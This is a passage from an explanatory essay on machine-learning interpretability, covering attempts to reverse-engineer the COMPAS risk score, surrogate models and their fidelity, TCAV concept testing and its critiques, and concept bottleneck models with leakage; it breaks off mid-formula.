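In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners presents the violence score as a weighted sum that does not include race. The score falls with age and age at first arrest, and rises with three subscales: history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work and education.

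Someone with no earlier arrests and the lowest value on every subscale should have the lowest possible score for their age. On a plot of score against age, the bottom edge of the points should therefore show the contribution of age alone. If the guide were right, that edge would be a straight line.

The violence score's edge curves with age, falling by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22, 0.070 up to about 34, 0.040 up to about 48, and 0.026 after that. ProPublica's regression had only three age bands, so it treated everyone between 25 and 45 as the same age.

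This matters because the black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants, according to Rudin, Wang and Coker's 2018 preprint. Both ages fall in the middle band, but on the reconstructed curve, a 27-year-old's violence score is 0.42 points higher than that of a 33-year-old with the same record. A regression that uses only these age bands will attribute some of that difference to other features that correlate with being younger, including race.

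Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and trained four types of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Including race improved the predictions only slightly. The linear model's typical error on the general score, for instance, fell from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account.

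But a small fall in error can hide a gap that matters. If half of the defendants were black and race were unrelated to the model's other features, a gap of 0.22 points between black and white defendants would produce that fall. On the general score's curve, 0.22 points corresponds to about four years of age for someone under 33. Such a gap could come from the subscales on work, education and drug use. The researchers had no data for these subscales and expected them to correlate with race. Their analysis shows that ProPublica's regression can't establish that COMPAS uses race, but it doesn't show that black and white defendants of the same age and record get the same scores.

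Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was only an informal description, and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. In a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. They had found little connection between the scores and criminal history, but a somewhat clearer pattern emerged when they switched to arrests. So, like ProPublica, they may have misdescribed the score because they couldn't see the formula.

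### Growing a tree by questioning the classifier

Neither team could run COMPAS on invented defendants, as the usual methods for building a global surrogate require. Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced an early method of this kind, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It imitates a neural network with a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a label.

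Ordinary tree-growing algorithms learn from labelled examples and soon run short of them. If each question splits the examples evenly, 1,000 examples leave only about 31 on each branch after five questions. TREPAN uses the network's outputs as labels, so it can generate more examples when it needs them. *X-TREPAN* (2015), which describes an extension of the method, explains that TREPAN sets a minimum number of examples for choosing a question. If the minimum is 1,000 and a branch has 31, TREPAN generates another 969 inputs for that branch and has the network classify them. TREPAN always extends the branch where another question would most increase fidelity, so a tree that stops early already contains the most valuable splits.

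TREPAN's questions can also be more complex than those of an ordinary tree. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), they can test whether at least M out of N conditions hold. For example, one question could test whether at least two of these are true of a person: under 25, more than three prior arrests, no job. An ordinary tree needs five yes-or-no questions to express that. Craven and Shavlik reported that the trees agreed closely with their networks and remained comprehensible.

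The original TREPAN handled only two classes and was designed for neural networks. Later methods relaxed both limits. ANN-DT, for example, labels artificial inputs with the black box's outputs and can extract a tree from any classifier. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes other variants, including one that first removes unimportant inputs from the network so the tree needs fewer rules.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) adds a statistical guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and such a guarantee has the form

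P(disagreement ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where disagreement is the proportion of inputs on which the tree and the classifier give different labels. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance of extracting a tree that disagrees with the classifier on no more than 5% of inputs. The paper's method, TREPAC, uses this framework to estimate how many examples it needs and how large the tree should be. The guarantee covers inputs drawn from the same source as the examples, which may not resemble the people a court sees. And it covers only the labels, so the tree may still ask about features that the classifier ignores.

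### Ninety per cent agreement

For a classifier f, a surrogate g and test inputs x₁ to xₙ,

fidelity(g) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[g(x_i) = f(x_i)]

where the bracket counts 1 if the surrogate and the classifier agree and 0 if they don't. Accuracy is a separate measure that compares predictions with what actually happened. A faithful copy of a bad classifier has high fidelity and low accuracy.

Rudin objects that a surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong about one decision in ten. For the people who most want an explanation, it can be much worse. If a classifier rates 100 out of 1,000 defendants as high risk, the surrogate "nobody is high risk" has 90% fidelity and explains none of those 100 ratings. A less silly surrogate might give these results:

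| Classifier's rating | Surrogate agrees | Surrogate disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Low risk | 780 | 20 | 800 |

Fidelity is again 90%, but the surrogate rates 40% of the classifier's high-risk defendants as low risk. If one of those 80 people asks why the classifier rated them high risk, the surrogate's rules can't explain the rating, because they produce a low-risk rating instead.

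Rudin then argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, we can't trust any of them. That seems too strong, because anyone with both outputs can identify the 80 people and not use the surrogate for them. The other 120 are a harder problem, because the surrogate gives them the right rating but perhaps for the wrong reason.

Correlated features make this likely. Suppose a secret classifier rates defendants as high risk if they are under 25, and uses nothing else. Of 1,000 defendants, 500 are under 25. Among these, 450 have no job and 450 live in the north of the city. Among the 500 older defendants, 50 have no job and 50 live in the north. A researcher who doesn't have their ages can fit two surrogates:

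- high risk if the person has no job
- high risk if the person lives in the north

Each approximation agrees with the classifier on 900 of 1,000 people, so both have 90% fidelity. One wrongly suggests that the classifier penalises unemployment, and the other wrongly suggests that it penalises an address. More records of the same kind wouldn't reveal these errors, but rerunning the classifier with a different job or address would, because the rating wouldn't change.

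Rudin and colleagues report something similar for COMPAS. For every model they built that used race, they found another that didn't and was almost as accurate. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici considered all the models that approximate COMPAS well and looked for those that depend most and least on race. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting one model's coefficient. People can also deliberately build classifiers that make surrogate explanations misleading.

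### Three rules instead of a secret

Rudin would call most surrogates "summaries of predictions", and would prefer courts not to need them. The alternative is a classifier that people can read, such as this one, which a program called CORELS learned from the Broward County data:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
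- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(proportion of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

so λ sets how much accuracy an additional rule must buy. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) used λ = 0.005, which means that a rule must reduce errors by at least half a percentage point to earn its place. On cases held back from training, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Both figures varied by nearly two points from one test set to another, so the difference is negligible.

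The rule list is a replacement for COMPAS, not a surrogate, because CORELS learned it from arrest data without using COMPAS scores. Two classifiers with these accuracies could disagree about as many as 67.5% of defendants, so a defendant can't use the list to find out why COMPAS gave them a score of 8.

The list also would not remove the racial disparity that ProPublica found. Like COMPAS, it has a much higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. Even the rule "predict an arrest if the person is 24 or younger" has a false positive rate about ten percentage points higher for black defendants, according to Rudin and colleagues' preprint. But the list lets everyone see where the disparity comes from and argue about whether age should count. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend that courts adopt this particular list.

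A short list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. Rudin notes that COMPAS requires more than 130 answers, so if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, most questionnaires will contain an error. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that most of the answers concern a person's needs and don't affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses no more than 26 of them. At the same error rate, about 23% of defendants would still have a mistake in those 26 answers, compared with about 3% if the classifier used only age, sex and prior offences.

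Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, found a mistake on his COMPAS form after being denied parole. He couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. With the three rules, he could have checked whether it had in a few seconds.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Both proposals seem reasonable for predicting arrests, where age and the number of past offences predict about as well as anything else. They would change less in fields such as image recognition, where many developers see an advantage in complex networks. Some image classifiers, however, can decide using concepts that people recognise.

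### Can a false model explain?

If courts or hospitals keep some black boxes, it matters whether an approximation can explain one. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls the main argument against such explanations the "rationalization objection". A surrogate uses a different algorithm from the classifier and sometimes gives different answers, so critics say it can only supply a convenient story about the decision.

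Fleisher replies that scientists learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, but it still shows why a tyre's pressure rises when it gets hot. The law stops working when the gas is close to turning into a liquid. If a surrogate is an idealised model in this sense, it can help people understand a classifier without matching it perfectly or working in the same way.

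Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reaches a similar conclusion by separating understanding from explanation. On the traditional view, an explanation must be true, and Páez thinks we usually can't give such explanations for an opaque network's decisions. Understanding, by contrast, can rest partly on falsehoods. It also depends on the audience. We can't expect a parole officer to learn as much about a model as a computer scientist would.

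Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reject the first step. They argue that a complete account of a network's calculations is still an explanation however long it gets, and that length only makes it harder for us to understand. They define interpretation as turning an explanation into a more understandable one, sometimes approximately. The dispute is partly about words, but their version has the advantage of keeping a true explanation to check the surrogate against. For COMPAS, that explanation is in the company's files.

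Some of the defence is practical. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite a study in which radiologists using an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also had heat maps. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. Hatherley and colleagues also report discouraging results, including a study in which explanations with no content produced about as much trust as real ones. They regard post hoc explanation as one useful tool among several. The radiology result is encouraging, but it concerns heat maps for single images, and better decisions don't show that the maps were faithful to the model.

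*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) sets stricter conditions. It argues that approximations can contribute to scientific knowledge if researchers acknowledge their limits and test them. The paper restricts this claim to models researchers can access, and mainly to cases where they want to learn about the world. A biologist could use a surrogate to form a hypothesis about a disease and then test it in the laboratory, even if the surrogate misdescribed the network. But a defendant wants to know about COMPAS itself, so a surrogate that misdescribes COMPAS has failed.

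### Was ProPublica's model a good idealisation?

Sorting ages into three bands is a common simplification that does no harm for some purposes. ProPublica's regression correctly shows that younger defendants tend to get higher scores. But it can't show whether race matters among people of the same age, because the bands erase age differences that are related to race. Whether the model is a good idealisation therefore depends on the question, and a single fidelity figure doesn't show which questions it suits.

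Physicists know where the ideal gas law fails because they can measure real gases. ProPublica couldn't test its model in a comparable way because it had only the scores that COMPAS had already given to real people. But it published its data and code, which allowed Rudin and colleagues to find the flaw four years later. Fleisher's defence requires knowing roughly where the approximation fails, which is very hard when the score is secret, so the episode supports Rudin on this point.

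The COMPAS case doesn't support the more general claim that approximations can't explain a classifier. The age curve is itself a post hoc approximation of COMPAS, fitted to about 100 people for each score, and it revealed something about the formula that the company's own guide had left out. It probably succeeded because Rudin and colleagues tried to recover only one component and stated the assumptions they needed, which is close to what Fleisher and Oh recommend.

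COMPAS is also an unusual black box because it is secret but not especially complicated. In the rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues report that Northpointe described it as a logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. Publishing that formula would help a defendant more than any surrogate could. The case for approximation is stronger for a deep network, which would still be unreadable if its weights were published.

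Northpointe says that every agency using its tools already has full access to the variables and scoring process. If so, Broward County could enter the same record with several different ages and publish the scores. A parole board could enter a disputed form twice, once with the mistake and once without.

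## Zebras, stripes and eye disease: testing whether a classifier uses a named concept

A heat map shows where in an image a classifier responds, but not which feature it is responding to. If the map for a zebra photograph highlights the animal's flank, the classifier may be responding to the stripes, the contrast between black and white, or the outline of something horse-shaped, and the map could look the same in each case. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* gives an example in which a classifier labelled a man and a woman "young". Grad-CAM highlighted the man's chin and the area around the woman's eyes, but the maps don't show what about the chin, for instance, led to the label.

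Kim and colleagues also object that each map covers a single picture, so anyone who wants to know whether ears matter for "cat" in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. They add that the user can't choose which concept a map is about. Their alternative, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), lets the user name a concept and supply example pictures of it. It then gives a number that measures how the network's score for a whole class responds to that concept. *ConEx* (2026) combines the two approaches by using concept vectors to draw heat maps.

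### From example pictures to a score

Each layer of a neural network turns a picture into a list of numbers, its activations, so every picture is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network up to a chosen layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of points with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the striped side. The examples needn't come from the network's training data. For one class, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.

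For each zebra picture, TCAV then computes how fast the "zebra" score changes when the activations move slightly in the striped direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the picture's activations, h turns activations into the class score, and v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. A gradient heat map measures the same kind of sensitivity to each pixel. The TCAV score is the proportion of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

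Take a layer with only two neurons. The striped examples have average activations of (5, 6) and the random ones (2, 2). If both groups are equally spread out in every direction, the concept's direction runs straight from one average to the other, along (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) at length 1. Four zebra pictures have these gradients:

| Picture | Gradient of the "zebra" score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
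| 1 | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The size of each derivative doesn't affect the score. If the first gradient were (100, −100), its derivative would be −20 and the average of the four would drop from 0.8 to −4.15, but the TCAV score would still be 0.75.

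Counting only signs is unreliable when derivatives are near zero. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that when a concept has no real influence, its derivatives are close to zero and their signs depend on which example pictures the user picked. More examples make the direction more precise, but if a derivative's true value is zero, the sign of its estimate is still random. They replace each count of 1 or 0 with Φ(αS), where Φ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and α sets its steepness. With α = 1, derivatives of 0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.504 and 0.496 instead of 1 and 0.

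A derivative of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one, so a picture whose score has levelled off counts against "striped" even if stripes produced that score. Plain gradients have the same problem.

Any set of pictures yields a direction, even a randomly chosen set. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. A weak influence can pass this test. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors from 0.5.

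### Zebras, cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two networks that recognise objects, Inception v3 and GoogLeNet. For "zebra", they compared "striped" with other textures, including "dotted". At one layer "dotted" got a high score but failed the consistency test. Among the directions that passed, "striped" always scored highest. Red mattered for fire engines and arms for dumbbells. TCAV also linked "female" to aprons and a particular race to ping-pong balls, although the networks' training labels included neither gender nor race.

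Most of these results are what people would have guessed, which makes them plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful. So the researchers also set up a test where they could find out what the networks relied on. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different proportion of captions replaced by random words. A network trained with correct captions could rely on the word instead of the object.

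To see whether each network relied on the image or the caption, the researchers tested the networks on pictures without captions. All four still did well on cabs, so they must have relied mainly on the image for that class. On cucumbers, the networks trained with noisier captions did better. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" matched these results in both classes.

The researchers then showed heat maps from two noise levels to 50 people recruited online, and asked how important the image and the caption were to the network. Participants identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is good evidence against judging such maps by eye, but it isn't an even comparison with TCAV, because nobody asked the participants to interpret TCAV scores. The researchers also knew to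 test "caption" because they had added the captions themselves.

### Which signs of eye disease?

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can threaten sight, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Doctors grade by looking for signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. This gave the researchers an independent list of signs the network should use, and they could test whether it used them.

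For level 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors rely on and low for one that isn't diagnostic. For level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did HMA, another category of aneurysm, which is more common at level 2. The network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, which Kim and colleagues consider consistent with the high HMA score. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less importance at level 1.

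A high HMA score for level 1 means that moving towards HMA raises the level 1 score in most level 1 pictures, which by itself would make the network choose level 1 more often. HMA could explain the mistakes only if it raised the level 2 score by more, and TCAV can't show that because it discards the size of each change. Reducing the importance of HMA for level 1 might have added to the errors.

### Readable but not used

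A network's activations can contain information that its decision doesn't depend on. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate people's ages from brain scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. They then tested 30 concepts using a linear probe, a simple model that tries to predict a concept from a network's activations or output. Apart from age itself, employment status scored highest, presumably because people retire as they get older. When the researchers controlled for age and the other leading concepts, they found no significant link between the network's estimate and employment.

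TCAV should avoid this mistake. As Schnoor and colleagues explain, the accuracy of the linear classifier shows whether a concept is present in the activations, and the derivatives show whether the class score is sensitive to it. Suppose one neuron responds only to stripes, another responds only to grass, and the class score equals the grass neuron's activation. The direction for "striped" is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0, 1), so the derivative is correctly zero for every picture.

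Suppose that a few of the striped examples show animals standing on grass, which tilts the direction slightly to (0.995, 0.1). The derivative becomes 0.1 for every picture and the TCAV score rises to its maximum of 1, although stripes still have no effect. New batches of random pictures won't expose the error, because the grass is in the striped examples, which stay the same. Real concepts also overlap like this. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", the three most similar pictures showed pinstripes.

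Rane and colleagues tested how much this matters with a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. They trained it on pictures that showed no microscope lens, then built nine test sets, adding a lens to a larger share of the melanomas in each. The network couldn't have learned the lens as a shortcut, but the TCAV scores for the lens stayed high. The results for an added timestamp, also absent from training, were erratic. The total importance was divided among 18 artefacts and diagnoses, so an even split would give each 5.6%, but the timestamp's share swung between 0.5% and 11% from one test set to the next.

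A network can still respond to something it never learned as a shortcut, as the cat-and-dog classifiers trained without watermarks did, so an unfamiliar lens might shift the melanoma score a little. TCAV would count a tiny shift as much as a large one, so some of these high scores may reflect the correct sign of the lens's effect but exaggerate its importance.

Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, analyses all the concepts and the diagnosis together. It divides the variation in a layer's activations among them and assigns any overlap between two to the stronger one. In the network trained without any pictures of the lens, ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to it. In networks trained with the lens on some melanomas, its share at the output rose with the proportion of pictures that included it, reaching 43%.

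The rule for overlaps reduces false alarms by design, but if two concepts nearly always occur together and the network uses the weaker one, the rule will identify the wrong one. The researchers therefore recommend a follow-up test. In one case, ICON indicated that a network for detecting binge drinking from brain scans relied on the person's sex. They retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, and its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

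### Different pictures, different stripes

In TCAV, "striped" means whatever distinguishes the example pictures from the others. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied one network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They learned directions in it for 32 concepts, once from each of two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. A direction usually distinguished pictures with the concept from pictures without it quite well within its own collection. But the two directions for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0). The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and slightly below zero for "rock".

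The researchers suspect that the collections differ too much in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. The researchers also fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's decisions from the labelled concepts. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstands, goals and ice rinks when they used ADE20k, but were playthings and roads when they used Pascal.

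The TCAV comparison measures differences in directions, not final scores. Two very different directions can still give derivatives with the same sign, so the comparison doesn't show how often two users with different pictures would reach opposite conclusions. But a TCAV score applies to a concept as one set of pictures defines it, so a score reported without describing the pictures is incomplete. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing pictures that resemble the network's training data.

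The user also has to choose a layer. *E-TCAV* (2026) reports that TCAV scores for the same concept can disagree across a network's layers. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) derives conditions under which the directions at two layers can't be consistent, and finds that a direction can also depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

### Concepts missing from the list

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thinks of. In the caption experiment, a user who tried "yellow" and "wheel" but not "caption" might have got sensible-looking scores and missed the shortcut. Some methods avoid this by searching for concepts without labels. Users could also test a very long list of concepts, but people have trouble using one. In studies with 125 people, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that participants recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in a picture when the explanation used eight concepts,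 and 57% when it used 32. Most wanted no more than 32, but existing methods often use hundreds.

Long lists also include concepts that are harder to detect than the class they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and each was harder for a model to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network detects the fittings first and infers the room from them.

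ICON at least estimates how much of a network's output a list of concepts doesn't account for. For the brain scans, age accounted for about 77% of the variation in the network's estimates, and about 22% matched neither age nor any of the 30 concepts. This remainder doesn't show which concept is missing, and there may not be one, because a listed concept can contribute to the remainder if the network represents it in a way that a linear method can't capture.

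### Does the label follow the thing it names?

In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) propose auditing concept explanations by covering parts of a picture and checking whether the reported concepts change as they should. They used 40 photographs of retinas and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Two systems supplied the concepts: MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model, which answered written questions about each photograph. They divided each photograph into about seven patches, blacked out 50 different combinations of them, and compared how much of a concept's evidence they had disturbed with how much the system's output changed.

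The vision-language model's output followed the covered evidence fairly well for blood vessels, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.71 across four collections of photographs. For lesions, the correlations were between 0.18 and 0.45, and none was statistically significant. When the researchers added an irrelevant hospital-style logo to the photographs, MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc barely changed in three of the four collections, but its explanations for blood vessels overlapped with the originals by only 25% to 43%.

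This supports checking each concept separately instead of trusting or rejecting a whole method. But the study didn't include a diagnostic classifier or TCAV, so it can't show whether any diagnosis depended on lesions. Mollapour and colleagues say their audit doesn't prove causation. The patches are also far too large to isolate a microaneurysm.

### Changing the concept itself

A more direct test of whether a classifier uses a concept is to change the concept and see whether the decision changes. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* does this with a generator, a network that redraws a photograph with a chosen feature added or removed. For a classifier that labels celebrities' faces "attractive" or "not attractive", the researchers estimated

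P(decision becomes "attractive" if the feature is added | feature absent, decision "not attractive")

and the equivalent for removing a feature. This is the probability of sufficiency. The table compares it with TCAV scores for the same changes. The sufficiency figures are for young people only.

| Change | TCAV, women | Sufficiency, women | TCAV, men | Sufficiency, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.995 | 0.034 | 0.977 | 0.003 |
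| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.011 | 0.085 | 0.011 | 0.214 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.745 | 0.574 | 0.714 | 0.147 |
| Add a five o'clock shadow | 0.256 | 0.139 | 0.251 | 0.117 |

According to TCAV, moving towards arched eyebrows raises the "attractive" score for nearly every face. Yet drawing them in changed the decision for only 3.4% of the women and 0.3% of the men. Part of this gap arises because TCAV counts any increase, however small, and a small increase rarely pushes a score past the decision threshold. That doesn't explain the second row, where removing arched eyebrows made 21.4% of the men "attractive", although TCAV indicates that it should lower the score for almost all of them. The researchers suggest that TCAV's direction for eyebrows may reflect correlated features.

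The generator may also be unreliable. Adding a five o'clock shadow changed the classifier's label to "attractive" for 13.9% of the women, about four times as many as adding arched eyebrows did. The classifier may really respond to stubble this way, or the generator may have changed more than the stubble. The researchers inspected samples to check, and they acknowledge that image quality could have affected the results.

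The method can also find influences that a heat map doesn't suggest. Turning the hair grey on the man whose chin Grad-CAM had highlighted changed the classifier's decision from "young" to "old". Among 1,505 people without grey hair whom the classifier considered young, the same edit changed the decision for 58% of the men and 18% of the women. Adding glasses changed it for only 0.2% of the people who weren't already wearing them. However, the grey-haired pictures were of poorer quality, which may account for some of the effect.

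Changing a concept also requires deciding what else should change with it. Makeup, for example, can make eyebrows look more arched and a nose more pointed. When the researchers let these features change too, adding makeup changed the decision to "attractive" for 41.0% of the young women who weren't wearing any, compared with 35.3% when the eyebrows and nose stayed the same. The researchers inferred which features affect others from patterns in the data and a language model's output, so a user who disagrees about the effects of makeup could get a different explanation of the same classifier.

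## Bird species and knee X-rays: classifiers built to decide through concepts

TCAV looks for concepts in a network that learned without them. A concept bottleneck model has them built in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older design for modern neural networks. It has two parts. A concept predictor takes a picture and estimates a list of concepts that people chose in advance, such as "black wings" or "bone spur". A class predictor then receives that list, and nothing else, and picks the class:

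ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

Here x is the picture, g the concept predictor, ĉ its list of predicted concepts, f the class predictor and ŷ the predicted class. The list is the bottleneck because f gets all its information about the picture from it.

Koh and colleagues built such models for two tasks. One was to name the species in 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten signs that radiologists use to grade it. People have to label the concepts in the training pictures, but not in new ones.

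The bird labels were unreliable, so the researchers settled them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label.

### Three ways to train the two parts

In independent training, g learns to predict the true concepts, f learns to predict the class from the true concepts, and the engineers join the two afterwards. Sequential training produces g in the same way but then trains f on g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise, over all training examples,

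L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

where y is the true class, c_j is the true value of concept j, and the two losses L measure errors in the class and the concepts. The number λ sets how much concept errors count. At λ = 0 they don't count at all, and the result is an ordinary classifier.

| Training | Knees: typical error in the grade | Birds: species wrong | Birds: concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
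| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not worsen performance, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The 9.3% in the last row comes from linear probes that Koh and colleagues fitted to the ordinary network to predict the concepts. They made almost three times as many mistakes as the bottleneck models, which is a reason to train with the concepts if they are known in advance.

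### Correcting a wing

A person who disagrees with a predicted concept can overwrite it and let f decide again. Take an invented model that separates goldfinches, which have black wings and a thick bill, from yellow warblers, which have neither. Let w be the predicted value for "black wings" and b the one for "thick bill":

goldfinch score = 3w + 2b

warbler score = 3(1 − w) + 2(1 − b)

For a goldfinch photographed in harsh light, the concept predictor gives w = 0.2 and b = 0.7. The goldfinch score is 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0 and the warbler score is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0, so the model picks the warbler. A birdwatcher sees that the wings are black and sets w to 1. The scores become 4.4 and 0.6, and the model picks the goldfinch.

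Koh and colleagues simulated an expert correcting the model's concepts by copying in the recorded labels. On knees, correcting just two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after the simulation had corrected several groups of related concepts, in random order. Both results depend on an expert who never makes a mistake. The bird result also overstates the benefit because every bird of a species has the same labels, so correcting many concepts nearly gives the model the species' name.

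The same operation gives explanations such as "if the model had not found the joint space too narrow, it would not have predicted severe arthritis". Such an explanation describes only how the model behaves. Koh and colleagues point out that a model could predict arthritis from swelling even if swelling doesn't cause it.

Correcting concepts doesn't always help. In a joint knee model trained with a very small λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the model's grades slightly less accurate.

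### When "black wings" means more than black wings

Correcting a concept's value can make the classification worse if the class predictor was using the old value for something else. Suppose goldfinches and crows both have black wings, and a joint model gives "black wings" a value of 0.9 for goldfinches and 0.6 for crows. Both values round to "yes", so the concept prediction is always right, but the class predictor can use the difference to tell the two species apart. If someone corrects a crow's 0.6 to 1, the crow looks more like a goldfinch to the class predictor. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the predicted value carries information that the concept's name doesn't cover.

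In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. The predictor's typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, and the best of them matched Koh's ordinary network, which had no concepts. The single concept value in the joint models must therefore have carried much more information than the concept's true value. The errors of the independent and sequential models stayed fairly close to the predictor's.

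Training g without any knowledge of the class isn't enough to fix this problem, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a concept predictor for "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining digit, so they couldn't help predict whether a digit was odd or even. A class predictor trained afterwards on the two predicted probabilities still got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

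This happens because a probability carries more information than a yes or a no. It depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and a 9 may lie closer to that boundary than a 0. Each concept's probability is therefore a rough coordinate for the picture, and several coordinates together locate it quite well.

Leakage can have serious consequences in medicine. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. If the model learns to encode that information in the value for "grade", a doctor who corrects the grade also erases what the model had inferred about the spread.

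### Measuring the leak

Concept accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues describe two models of simple 3D shapes that both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model still did as well as a class predictor trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of it.

They propose measuring leakage with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For concept i,

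CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

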